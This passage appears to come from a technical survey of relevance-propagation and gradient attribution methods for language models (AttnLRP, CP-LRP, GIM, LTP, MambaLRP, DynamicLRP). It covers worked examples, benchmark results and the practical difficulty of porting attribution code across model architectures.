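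Attention multiplies computed quantities twice. Each position has a query, a key and a value, which are three vectors that the model computes from the residual stream. The query at the receiving position times the key at the sending position gives an attention score. Softmax turns the scores into weights $a_{ij}$, and the weights multiply the value vectors $\mathbf{v}_j$. Entry $p$ of the output is $o_{ip} = \sum_j a_{ij} v_{jp}$, and AttnLRP divides its relevance by combining the epsilon rule for the sum with the equal split for each product:

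$$R(a_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{ij} v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip} + \varepsilon}\, R(o_{ip}), \qquad R(v_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij} v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip} + \varepsilon}\, R(o_{ip})$$

Suppose one position attends to two others with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are the single numbers 5 and 10. The output is 4 + 2 = 6. If the output's relevance is also 6, the first value and its weight each receive a relevance of 2, and the second value and its weight each receive 1.

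Softmax is harder to handle because it produces something from nothing. When all $N$ scores are zero, every weight is still $1/N$, as though the function had a hidden bias. AttnLRP approximates softmax by its slope at the actual scores. With $e_j$ for the score of position $j$ and $a_j$ for its weight, the rule is

$$R(e_j) = e_j \Big( R(a_j) - a_j \sum_k R(a_k) \Big)$$

For attention scores of 2 and 0, the softmax weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score gets a relevance of 2 × (1 − 0.88), or about 0.24, and the second gets 0. The hidden bias absorbs the other 0.76, so AttnLRP doesn't conserve relevance at this step.

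Earlier versions of LRP enforced conservation here by assigning the bias's share of the relevance to the scores. Achtibat and colleagues show how this can fail badly. A score of zero may receive relevance, which the next backward step divides by zero plus a tiny $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, the relevance grows a millionfold.

### Fixing the attention weights

Ali and colleagues had avoided the softmax problem by treating the attention weights as fixed numbers. Attention then becomes a linear layer, and all the relevance goes to the value vectors. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it assigns relevance of 4 and 2 to the two values and none to the weights.

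CP-LRP therefore assigns relevance to the information that attention moves, but not to whatever determined where the model attends. In the prompt about Maria, the word "back" might shape the query that makes the last position attend to "Oslo". CP-LRP would assign "back" no relevance for this effect, while AttnLRP would pass some relevance to it through the query.

### One altered gradient pass

Neither method requires software that calculates relevances layer by layer. Ali and colleagues noticed that their two rules amount to ordinary gradient × input in a network where the normalisation divisors and attention weights are constants. In practice, a programmer marks these quantities so that backpropagation doesn't pass through them. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, extended this approach to AttnLRP. The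 model's output stays the same, and only the backward pass changes:

| Operation | Change for AttnLRP | Change for CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | none | none |
| Activation function | use output ÷ input instead of the slope | same |
| Normalisation | block the gradient through the divisor | same |
| Attention weight × value | halve both gradients | block the gradient through the weight |
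| Softmax, query × key | leave softmax alone, halve the product's gradients | no relevance arrives |

The change to the activation function also prevents some vanishing gradients. SiLU, a common activation function in recent models, has a slope of zero at an input of about −1.28, so an ordinary gradient doesn't pass back through it there. Its output divided by its input is about 0.22 at that point, so relevance still passes back.

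To implement the product rule, a programmer can write $ab$ as $0.5ab$ plus a second $0.5ab$ that backpropagation treats as a constant. The value is still $ab$, but each factor receives half the usual gradient. Arras and colleagues found that this implementation ran 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software on a Llama 3.2 model, and nearly twice as fast on BERT.

The attributions still depend on which output score is passed back. According to LXT's *Quickstart*, a tutorial for an LRP software library, GPT-2's logits are mostly negative, so attributions that divide up a logit can have reversed signs. The tutorial suggests subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary from the logit being explained. This is close to Yin and Neubig's contrastive scores, with the average of all tokens as the foil.

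### First results on LLaMA 2 and Mixtral

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on models that newer ones have since superseded. For LLaMA 2 7B, they replaced tokens in order of relevance, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most, and measured the area between the two resulting output curves. A larger area is better, because with a good ranking the output collapses early in the first case and late in the second.

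| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| IG | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |

The comparison with gradient × input is the most informative, because AttnLRP takes about the same computation and differs only in its changes to the backward pass. The comparison with IG is less fair, because Achtibat and colleagues used 20 steps for IG, the default in their software, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues needed for a translation model.

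Achtibat and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring token belonged to the marked answer in a question-answering text. For Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, it did for 96% of questions with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. For Flan-T5, which has no expert layers, the figures were 94% and 91%. They attribute the wide gap on Mixtral to its extra multiplications and softmax steps, including the softmax that weights its experts. The test compares heatmaps with human-marked answers, so it measures plausibility. AtMan's positive scores overlapped better with the whole answer than AttnLRP's did (0.83 against 0.72).

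### The same function with different scores

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects that AttnLRP's scores depend on how a programmer arranges a calculation. Implementation invariance is the requirement that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. Leave-one-out meets this requirement because it uses only outputs.

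Their example is $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, so $y$ is 24. A network can multiply the first two inputs and then the third, or the last two and then the first. AttnLRP splits the relevance in half at each multiplication:

| Calculation | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

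In the first arrangement, $x_3$ gets 12 and the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$ gets 12, which is then split into 6 for each. In the second, $x_1$ gets 12, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 6 each. The input that enters the calculation last gets the most, whatever its value.

Setting any input to zero makes $y$ zero, so each leave-one-out score is 24 and the three add up to 72. A method whose scores must add up to 24 can't reproduce them. Plain gradient × input gives 24 for each input because it doesn't conserve the total of a product. IG with a zero baseline does conserve the total, and it gives each input 8 in both arrangements, so conservation alone doesn't cause the disagreement between them. AttnLRP's rule would also give each input 8 if it treated the calculation as one product with three factors.

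The same problem can arise without any multiplication of inputs. The function used earlier to illustrate saturation, $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, equals $\min(x, 1)$. At $x = 2$, a network that applies $\min(x, 1)$ as a single activation function passes the full relevance of 1 to $x$. A network that computes the longer form leaves all the relevance with the bias of 1 in the last step, so $x$ gets 0.

You et al. also tested the objection on trained networks that classify small images of handwritten digits. They used linear attention, which omits softmax, so the product of queries, keys and values can be computed starting from either end. Two networks that used these different orders had the same weights and predictions, but the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was only 0.79, compared with 1.0 for IG and leave-one-out.

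Softmax prevents this regrouping in an ordinary transformer, because the model has to combine queries and keys before it can compute the attention weights. The order is therefore fixed, and the same model always produces the same AttnLRP scores. But the order affects how much credit each factor gets. The values join the calculation last and receive half the relevance, while the queries and keys share what remains after softmax. This pattern of 12, 6 and 6 comes from the structure of the calculation, not from measuring which factor mattered more. You et al. suggest deriving rules for larger blocks of attention as a possible remedy, but they don't develop one.

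### Which reference should count

In the digit experiment, IG was perfectly invariant but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, and AttnLRP's correlations were close to zero. Invariance therefore doesn't guarantee that scores match the effects of removal. You and colleagues next compared the methods on BERT, using short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They hid one token at a time to obtain leave-one-out scores, and they also measured the gap between the two removal orders, as in the LLaMA 2 test:

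| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP matched leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP on the short sentences, but only slightly better on the full reviews. When You and colleagues used CP-LRP's rule in only some layers, most of the improvement came from the middle and later ones. They attribute AttnLRP's weaker match to its softmax rule, because the slope of softmax can be small when several attention scores are large and similar, even though removing one of the tokens would change the output a lot.

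But leave-one-out did poorly at ranking tokens for removal in groups. Its gap on the full reviews was less than half that of either LRP method. A long review usually repeats the same opinion in different words, and leave-one-out misses this redundancy. A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence that a method fails to identify what the prediction depends on.

Leave-one-out is the right reference for the effect of deleting a single token. Removing tokens in groups is a better reference for a user who wants to find all the material that supported an answer, although the remaining text is less like the model's training data. AttnLRP has the stronger record on group removal, beating CP-LRP on both LLaMA 2 datasets and narrowly on SST, but losing on IMDB.

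BERT also isn't autoregressive, and You and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other architectures. The better method can vary even among autoregressive models. On subject–verb agreement, Arras and colleagues found that AttnLRP did better than the version with fixed attention weights on Llama 3 but worse on GPT-2, and they could not explain the difference.

### GIM and self-repair inside attention

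Redundancy is also a problem within a single attention head. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a position that divides its attention equally between two others carrying the same information. If the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, the output is 1. If one of the two large attention scores is removed, softmax shifts its weight to the other and the output stays at 1. The output falls only when both scores are removed. Interpretability researchers call cases like this, in which the rest of a network compensates for a removed part, self-repair.

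Gradients miss the same contribution. Let $c_j$ be the effect on the output of attending fully to position $j$. The gradient with respect to its attention score is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j} = a_j \Big( c_j - \sum_k a_k c_k \Big)$$

The term in brackets is the difference between position $j$'s contribution and the weighted average contribution of all positions. When the positions that receive attention all contribute the same amount, this difference is zero, and so is the gradient.

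Edin and colleagues checked how common this is by removing the two largest attention scores separately and together. In Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects.

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) makes three changes to backpropagation. Like AttnLRP, it treats the normalisation divisors as constants and halves the gradients of products. The third change is new. GIM runs the model normally, but for the backward pass it recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2, dividing the attention scores by 2 before softmax. This spreads the weights more evenly.

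With attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 and contributions of 1, 1 and 0, the formula gives about 0.0045 for each of the first two positions. With the temperature-2 weights it gives about 0.03, because the third position has more weight and lowers the average further. Raising the temperature can't help if every position contributes the same amount, because each contribution then equals the average and the formula gives zero at any temperature.

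GIM scores each token by multiplying the altered gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and that of a space. Edin and colleagues tested it on six datasets with seven Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. To measure comprehensiveness, they replaced tokens with spaces, starting with the highest-scored, and averaged the fall in the output relative to its original value. To measure sufficiency, they replaced the lowest-scored tokens first; here a small fall is better.

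GIM had the best scores in most combinations of model and dataset, but its lead over AttnLRP was often small. On the Twitter sentiment dataset, which played no part in choosing the temperature, comprehensiveness was as follows for the five models that had results for both:

| Model | GIM | AttnLRP | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
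| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Most of GIM's improvement over gradient × input came from the two changes it shares with AttnLRP. The softmax change helped further on most models but sometimes made the scores less faithful on the smaller Qwen model, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than the others'. Edin and colleagues can't show that the softmax change works by correcting for self-repair, because a higher temperature alters the gradients in other ways too.

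Edin and colleagues defend giving credit to redundant parts with an analogy from Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. Removing one soldier would not have saved the prisoner, yet both are responsible. By the same reasoning, two mentions of Oslo that the model used should both score highly. They argue that backup components that become active only after something else has been removed should get no credit, because they contributed nothing to the original output.

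### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) sends a direction back through the network instead of a set of shares. Every token in the vocabulary has a row in the final matrix, and moving the model's last vector in the direction of that row raises the token's logit. The method, LTP, starts with the chosen token's row and computes, layer by layer, the direction at each earlier position that would have the same effect. At the bottom of the network, each input token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the direction at its position. This takes one forward and one backward pass.

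LTP carries the direction through attention by weighting each route. The default weights are 0.5 for the value route and 0.25 each for the query and key routes. Many recent models have gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply two computed vectors, and LTP gives each factor 0.5. It also uses AttnLRP's softmax rule and holds the normalisation divisors fixed. AttnLRP's repeated halving produces the same weights, so default LTP is very close to AttnLRP, although it starts from a different idea.

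Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters by setting token embeddings to zero. They measured how much of the correct token's probability remained when they kept only the top-scored tokens, and how much remained when they removed those tokens. The overall score is the first measure minus the second, across different numbers of tokens:

| Method | Factual completions | Question answering | Film reviews |
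|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention averaged over layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| IG | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |

LTP's advantage was small in question answering, where the answer is usually in one short passage, and largest on film reviews, where many words express the sentiment. Jantsch and colleagues report the same ordering on five other models, including one with 32 billion parameters. But they didn't compare LTP with AttnLRP or CP-LRP, the methods most similar to it, so the results are further evidence for this family of rules but don't show that LTP improves on those two.

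LTP's scores for internal components were also compared with those from activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from a different prompt and measures the effect. On a task that requires the model to work out which of two people received something, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 across the 1,024 attention heads, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so their order was largely noise. The comparison supports LTP's ranking of the important heads but doesn't test its token scores.

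LTP's token scores don't add up to the logit. The hidden biases in softmax absorb about 2.3% in each layer, and by the time the scores reach the embeddings, the average gap is 0.73 on a scale where zero means full conservation. Gradient × input has a gap of 1.01. LTP scores can be used to rank tokens, but a score of 3 doesn't mean 3 units of the logit.

Changing the route weights gives some evidence on the choice between AttnLRP and CP-LRP. CP-LRP credits only the information that moves, which corresponds to putting all the weight on the value route and none on the gates of the feed-forward blocks. On factual completions, token scores were most faithful when these routes received 50% to 70% of the weight, while scores for internal components were best at about 20%. The best way to divide credit between what attention moves and what directs it therefore depends on what the analyst wants to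 explain.

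## Why attribution code is tied to model families, and how it is made general

LRP is hard to move from one model to another because it changes the backward pass. A programmer has to find every activation function, normalisation layer and attention product in a model's code, then alter how gradients pass through them. Deleting a sentence from the input and rerunning the model requires none of this. The work needed to support a new model family therefore depends mostly on how much a method relies on the network's internals.

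### What a method has to know

Leave-one-out, *ContextCite* and MExGen need only a way to send text to a model and get back a response or its probability. FeatureSHAP, presented in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), also uses only the model's inputs and outputs to estimate Shapley values for meaningful parts of a programming instruction. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* lists five removal methods for language models: leave-one-out, exact and sampled Shapley values, LIME and KernelSHAP. For these, the model only has to follow the calling conventions of Hugging Face, the company whose Transformers library contains the code for most open models.

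Gradient norms, gradient × input and IG also need the input embeddings and automatic differentiation. PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, provides automatic differentiation for models written in it. The main model-specific detail is the location of the embedding table. In an example by Miglani and colleagues, the user gives Captum the name "model.embed_tokens", which is correct for Llama but not for GPT-2. Hugging Face models also have a standard function that returns the embedding table, whatever its name. Inseq, a toolkit for explaining text generation, builds on Captum's methods, and *Interpreto* (2025) offers ten attribution methods for Hugging Face classifiers and text generators.

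Attention rollout, value zeroing, ALTI and the LRP methods need access to particular parts of the network. For value zeroing, Inseq requires the name of each model class's attention module and the name of the variable in that module's code that holds the value vectors. For GPT-2, these are "attn" and "value". Inseq stops with an error if the model class isn't registered. Renaming the value variable in the model's code would break value zeroing, even though the model itself would be unchanged.

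| What the method needs | Examples | Work for a new model family |
|---|---|---|
| Text in, text or probabilities out | leave-one-out, ContextCite, MExGen | usually none |
| Input embeddings and gradients | gradient × input, IG | at most, locate the embedding table |
| Named internal parts | attention rollout, value zeroing, ALTI, AttnLRP | find and adapt each part |

### Names and shapes

Even a single model's parts can have different names in different implementations. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) compares the Hugging Face version of Gemma 4 with a version in Tunix, a library for Google's chips. The matrix that produces queries is called "q_proj" in Hugging Face and "q_einsum" in Tunix. Hugging Face stores the key and value matrices separately, while Tunix combines them in one array with an extra dimension. Code that looks for the value matrix by name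 would therefore not find it in Tunix, even though the weights are the same.

Several libraries are designed to hide these differences. *nnterp* (2025) renames the parts of each model to a standard set, such as "self_attn" for attention and "mlp" for the feed-forward block. If the automatic renaming fails, the user supplies a table of names. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, standardizes more than names. Its *Architecture Adapter Specification* requires each architecture to have an adapter that defines the model's settings, maps its parts to standard names and reshapes its weights. TransformerLens now supports more than 9,000 models in over 50 architecture families.

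A common name doesn't guarantee a common structure, however. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) gives the shapes of the matrices:

$$W_Q \in \mathbb{R}^{(h_q d_h) \times d}, \qquad W_K, W_V \in \mathbb{R}^{(h_{kv} d_h) \times d}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the residual-stream vector, $d_h$ is the length of each head's vectors, and $h_q$ and $h_{kv}$ are the numbers of query heads and key/value heads. With 32 query heads and 8 key/value heads, four query heads share each key/value head. Code that pairs query head 20 with value head 20 fails because value head 20 doesn't exist, and zeroing one value head changes the output of four query heads. Backpropagation sums the gradients from all four without special code, so this obstacle affects methods that handle heads individually much more than gradient methods.

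Families also combine these features in different ways. TransformerLens' adapter for Apertus models, for example, has to handle normalised queries and keys, grouped-query attention, and feed-forward blocks without a gate.

### Gates, fused attention and experts

Many recent models do have gated feed-forward blocks, which compute

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

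where $\sigma$ is an activation function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. GPT-2's blocks contain no such product. If a programmer reuses LRP code written for GPT-2 on a gated model, nothing halves the product's gradients, and the block passes back twice the relevance it received. Suppose the feed-forward blocks receive 10% of the relevance in every layer. The total then grows by 10% per layer, and after 32 layers it is about 21 times too large. The program still produces a heatmap, with no error message.

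Attention rollout needs the full matrix of attention weights, which fused attention kernels don't store. A fused kernel is a routine that computes the whole attention output at once on the graphics chip, working in small pieces to save time and memory. Users can usually switch to "eager" attention, which computes the weights as a separate step but needs more memory. According to Inseq's change log, a bug made value zeroing unusable with PyTorch's fused attention until its developers fixed it. Before then, users of some Gemma models had to request eager attention themselves.

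AttnLRP can work with fused attention because it doesn't need access to the attention weights. According to LXT's documentation, programmers should halve the gradients of the query, the key and the final output. Halving the output's gradient halves everything that passes back to the weights and values. Halving the gradients of the query and key as they leave the kernel has the same effect as halving the gradient of their product inside it. CP-LRP is simpler, since blocking the gradient at the query and key prevents relevance from passing through the weights.

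In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores the experts for each token, selects the top few, and adds up their outputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{T}_k(x)} g_e(x)\,E_e(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_k(x)$ is the set of $k$ selected experts, $E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $g_e(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. Anyone implementing LRP has to decide whether the router's weights should receive relevance as well as the experts' outputs. Comparing two inputs is also harder, because each expert has its own gate and the two inputs may go to different experts. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) had divided the difference between paired inputs into a part due to the gate and a part due to the other factor, but abandoned this for mixture-of-experts models for that reason. The layer still adds its total output to the residual stream, so methods that use only that total are unaffected.

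### LXT: one patch for each family

LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, shows how much of this work is necessary in practice. Most of a network needs no change, for a reason set out in LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*. The epsilon rule multiplies by a layer's input and divides by its output. When layers follow one another, most of these operations cancel. For a feed-forward block with $x_2 = W_1 x_1$ and $z = W_2\,\text{SiLU}(x_2)$, and ignoring the tiny $\varepsilon$, the relevance at the input is

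$$x_1 \odot W_1^\top \Big( \frac{\text{SiLU}(x_2)}{x_2} \odot W_2^\top \frac{R}{z} \Big)$$

PyTorch already multiplies by $W_2^\top$ and $W_1^\top$ during backpropagation. The only missing term is the activation's output divided by its input, so a programmer has to replace the activation's backward step and make the changes to normalisation and attention described earlier.

LXT makes these replacements by monkey patching, or swapping functions in a running program without editing its files. In LXT's Llama example, the user first patches the attention, normalisation and feed-forward functions in Hugging Face's Llama code, then loads the model. The user then runs the prompt from its embeddings, backpropagates from a logit, and multiplies each embedding by its gradient. These last three steps are the same for every supported family, but each family needs its own patch.

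Attribution code also depends on details of the surrounding software. The example saves memory by recomputing intermediate results during the backward pass, but Hugging Face allows this only in training mode. In that mode many models use dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, so the heatmap would change from run to run. The patch therefore sets the dropout rate to zero.

The current project page for LXT, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, lists Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers as supported. It lists Qwen 3 as experimental, with the warning "Attribution skewed toward first token". The separate documentation lists Qwen 2 and 3 together without this warning. Neither list includes Mixtral, though the developers describe the one in the documentation as incomplete. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Mixtral with the original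 version of the software, which the developers no longer maintain.

For GPT-2, the project's page recommends contrastive explanations because of the negative logits described earlier. LXT's tutorial adds that the developers have no formal benchmark for this advice. It suggests CP-LRP as an alternative, following the finding by Arras and colleagues that AttnLRP did worse on GPT-2.

The warning about Qwen 3 doesn't include a cause, and a heatmap can't identify it. Autoregressive models often attend heavily to the first token, so some of the relevance assigned to that token could be genuine. It could also be an error that builds up as relevance passes back through many layers. Changing the first token and measuring the effect on the target score would help distinguish these possibilities.

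Patches can also stop working when the model code changes. According to LXT's documentation, Hugging Face regularly updates its models and breaks code that depends on them. The developers tested LXT with version 4.52.4 of the Transformers library, while Debian Linux has packaged version 5.12.1. After such an update, a patch might fail with an error, or it might replace a function that the model no longer calls, in which case the user would get ordinary gradients labelled as AttnLRP.

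### MambaLRP: rules for a layer that isn't attention

No renaming or patch for a known layer helps when an architecture replaces attention altogether. Mamba models use state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next. At each position $t$, a layer computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input, $h_t$ is the running summary and $y_t$ is the output. The layer computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input, so what it keeps or discards can depend on that input. The layer has no attention weights to read. Even routine checks can depend on the architecture. According to a comment in TransformerLens' code, state-space models lack the transformer-shaped parts that the library's automatic verification assumes.

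Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, show how to derive rules for such a layer. They start from gradient × input, work out where the total relevance changes on its way back through the network, and alter the backward pass at those points. They found three:

- The activation function SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the input. They treat that number as a constant.
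- The state-space layer multiplies its inputs by $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$, which depend on the input as well. They treat all three as constants.
- A gate multiplies the layer's output by another computed vector, which doubles the relevance. They halve the gradients, as AttnLRP does for products.

For example, suppose $A_t h_{t-1}$ is 2 and $B_t x_t$ is 6, so $h_t$ is 8. The state-space rule holds the parameters constant, so it divides a relevance of 8 into 2 for the earlier text and 6 for the current input. If $B_t$ were proportional to $x_t$, plain gradient × input would give $x_t$ 12 instead of 6, because a small increase in $x_t$ also raises $B_t$.

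The state-space rule made by far the largest difference. On short film reviews, the gap between the two removal orders (larger is better) was 1.98 with all three rules, 1.94 without the SiLU rule, 1.72 without the gate rule, and 0.58 without the state-space rule. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, MambaLRP scored 1.16, an LRP version that corrected only the normalisation layers scored 0.82, and IG scored 0.32. Gradient × input did no better than random. MambaLRP takes about as long as gradient × input.

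As with CP-LRP's fixed attention weights, a word receives no relevance for making the layer keep or discard something. The evaluation also used classification tasks, so it provides less evidence about how well the method explains next-token predictions.

### Rules for tensor operations

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues point out that their rules apply wherever similar components occur, such as the gates in other recent architectures. A programmer can go further and write rules for the basic operations that make up all layers. These operations act on tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and include addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping. When a model runs with gradient tracking on, PyTorch records them in a computation graph, with a node for each operation and links to the operations whose results it used. An LRP program can follow this graph backwards and apply a rule at each node, whether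 the model is Llama or Mamba.

DynamicLRP, a framework from December 2025, takes this approach. Its main difficulty is that the graph doesn't store everything LRP needs. To backpropagate through an addition, PyTorch passes the same gradient to both terms, so it doesn't save their values. LRP needs these values because it divides relevance between the terms in proportion to them.

DynamicLRP handles this with what it calls a Promise, which postpones the division until the missing values are available. Suppose an addition has a relevance of 8 and the graph has stored neither of its terms. DynamicLRP then works as follows:

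1. It creates a Promise at the addition and follows both branches backwards, recording each operation on the way.
2. On each branch it stops at the first node whose output it can read or recompute from stored values.
3. It replays the recorded operations forwards from there and finds that the two terms were 6 and −2.
4. It divides the relevance into 12 and −4 and sends each share back along its recorded branch.

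If a branch reaches another addition before finding a stored value, DynamicLRP creates a second Promise and resolves it before the first. A deadlock can arise when a branch needs a value from a node that is waiting for relevance from the postponed division. The program then looks ahead along the branch for the value without passing any relevance. The recorded paths don't change between runs of the same graph, so later runs can reuse them. In theory, the running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph, as it does for an ordinary backward pass, but storing the graph and the Promises takes extra memory.

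DynamicLRP's rules for 47 operations covered 99.92% of 31,465 graph nodes from 15 architectures for text, images and audio. (The figures for the individual models add up to 30,865, which gives the same percentage.) The 25 nodes without a rule, one in an audio model and 24 in Mamba, were all variants of simple operations, and rules for them look easy to add. Still, a high percentage can be misleading, because one uncovered operation in each layer may be enough to interrupt the backward pass.

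Coverage also doesn't show that the scores are correct. The 15 architectures include GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, but the text evaluation used only RoBERTa-large (335 million parameters) and Flan-T5-large (780 million), neither of which is decoder-only. On a question-answering dataset, the highest-scoring token was inside the human-marked answer for 93.7% of questions with RoBERTa and 95.1% with Flan-T5. These figures measure agreement with human annotations, not how well DynamicLRP works on large autoregressive models. DynamicLRP had a rule for every node in Qwen 3, but that doesn't show whether it would produce the same skew that LXT's developers observed.

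DynamicLRP and AttnLRP can be compared more directly on images, where both had a gap of 1.46 between removal orders for a vision transformer. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second and AttnLRP 6.0, but DynamicLRP used 1.6 gigabytes of memory and AttnLRP 0.96. DynamicLRP got this result with settings chosen for the vision transformer, which sent relevance only through the values and skipped softmax. For Flan-T5, it used AttnLRP's rules. The program ran on both models without architecture-specific code, but someone still had to choose suitable rules for each.

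autoLRP, which Waleed Alasad released in 2026, also works on PyTorch's graph but obtains the missing values differently. The user wraps the model's input, and the library replaces a handful of operations with versions that save what the rules need. It also writes out fused attention as ordinary operations. If no rule covers a node, autoLRP reports an error, which is safer than silently falling back on ordinary gradients. Its examples include next-word prediction with GPT-2 and sentiment classification with BERT, but the project's page gives no measurements of faithfulness.

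A graph of basic operations lacks some information that layer names would provide. CP-LRP has to block relevance to the attention weights, but in the graph, the product of weights and values looks like any other matrix multiplication. autoLRP therefore uses analysers that label nodes with facts such as which factor came from a softmax. It still relies on some knowledge of the architecture, expressed as patterns in the graph instead of module names.

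Attributions from rules for single operations can also depend on how the code groups its calculations, the objection that You and colleagues illustrated with a product of three numbers. This can happen in Mamba, where $B_t$ is itself a product of two computed quantities, so $B_t x_t$ has three factors. If every multiplication splits relevance equally, $x_t$ gets half when the code multiplies it last and a quarter when the code multiplies it by one of the other factors first. A programmer could reorder these multiplications to save time and change every heatmap without changing the model's output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues avoid this by treating the whole of $B_t$ as a constant, but a general program has to recognise $B_t$ before it can do the same.

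### Expert routing: a method that runs but loses completeness

A method that doesn't need the names of a model's internal parts can still run without errors on a model that violates its assumptions. The completeness of IG depends on the target score having no jumps, but a mixture-of-experts router can cause one by switching experts after a tiny change in the input. If the logit rises by 10 along the path and 3 of that comes from a single jump, the IG scores add up to only 7, however many steps are used, because the gradients don't capture the jump.

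Nguyen measured this on OLMoE-1B-7B with 60 questions. The completeness residual is the difference between the sum of the scores and the true change in the logit, as a percentage of that change. In one version of the experiment, the router selected experts afresh at every step. In the other, Nguyen stored the selection made for the real input and used it at every step, while the weights of the selected experts could still vary. The median residuals were:

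| Steps | Experts selected afresh | Selection held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With 20 steps and fresh selection, the median was 56%, so going from 20 to 50 steps made the result worse. The usual advice to add steps until the scores add up is therefore unreliable here. Holding the selection fixed reduced the residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200. Nguyen ran the same code on a linear model, where the correct answer is known, and the error was below 0.001%, so an ordinary programming error is an unlikely explanation. Small pilots on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral gave similar results, though neither version settled at a low residual.

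The remaining 17% shows that the jumps are not the only source of error. Fixing the experts also means that the scores describe a model that can't switch experts, which differs from the deployed model whenever a changed prompt would lead the router to choose others. In the Attribution Contract's terms, the expert selection is part of the conditioning, so a matching removal test should hold it fixed too.

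The rankings were still useful even though the IG scores failed completeness. Removing tokens in the order of their IG scores beat random orderings for 91% of the explained tokens. When Nguyen started from an input without the tokens and restored them in order of their scores, the IG order beat random for 78%. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with success in these tests (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

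A random order is easy to beat, and these results come from one model, but they suggest that the residual is a poor guide to whether the tokens are in a useful order. The residual matters much more for a claim that a token accounted for 3 of the logit's 10 units, because with a residual of 47% those units have little meaning.

### Checks for a ported implementation

Nguyen's linear test is one of several inexpensive checks that can find errors when a programmer moves an attribution method to a new model. Each detects different mistakes:

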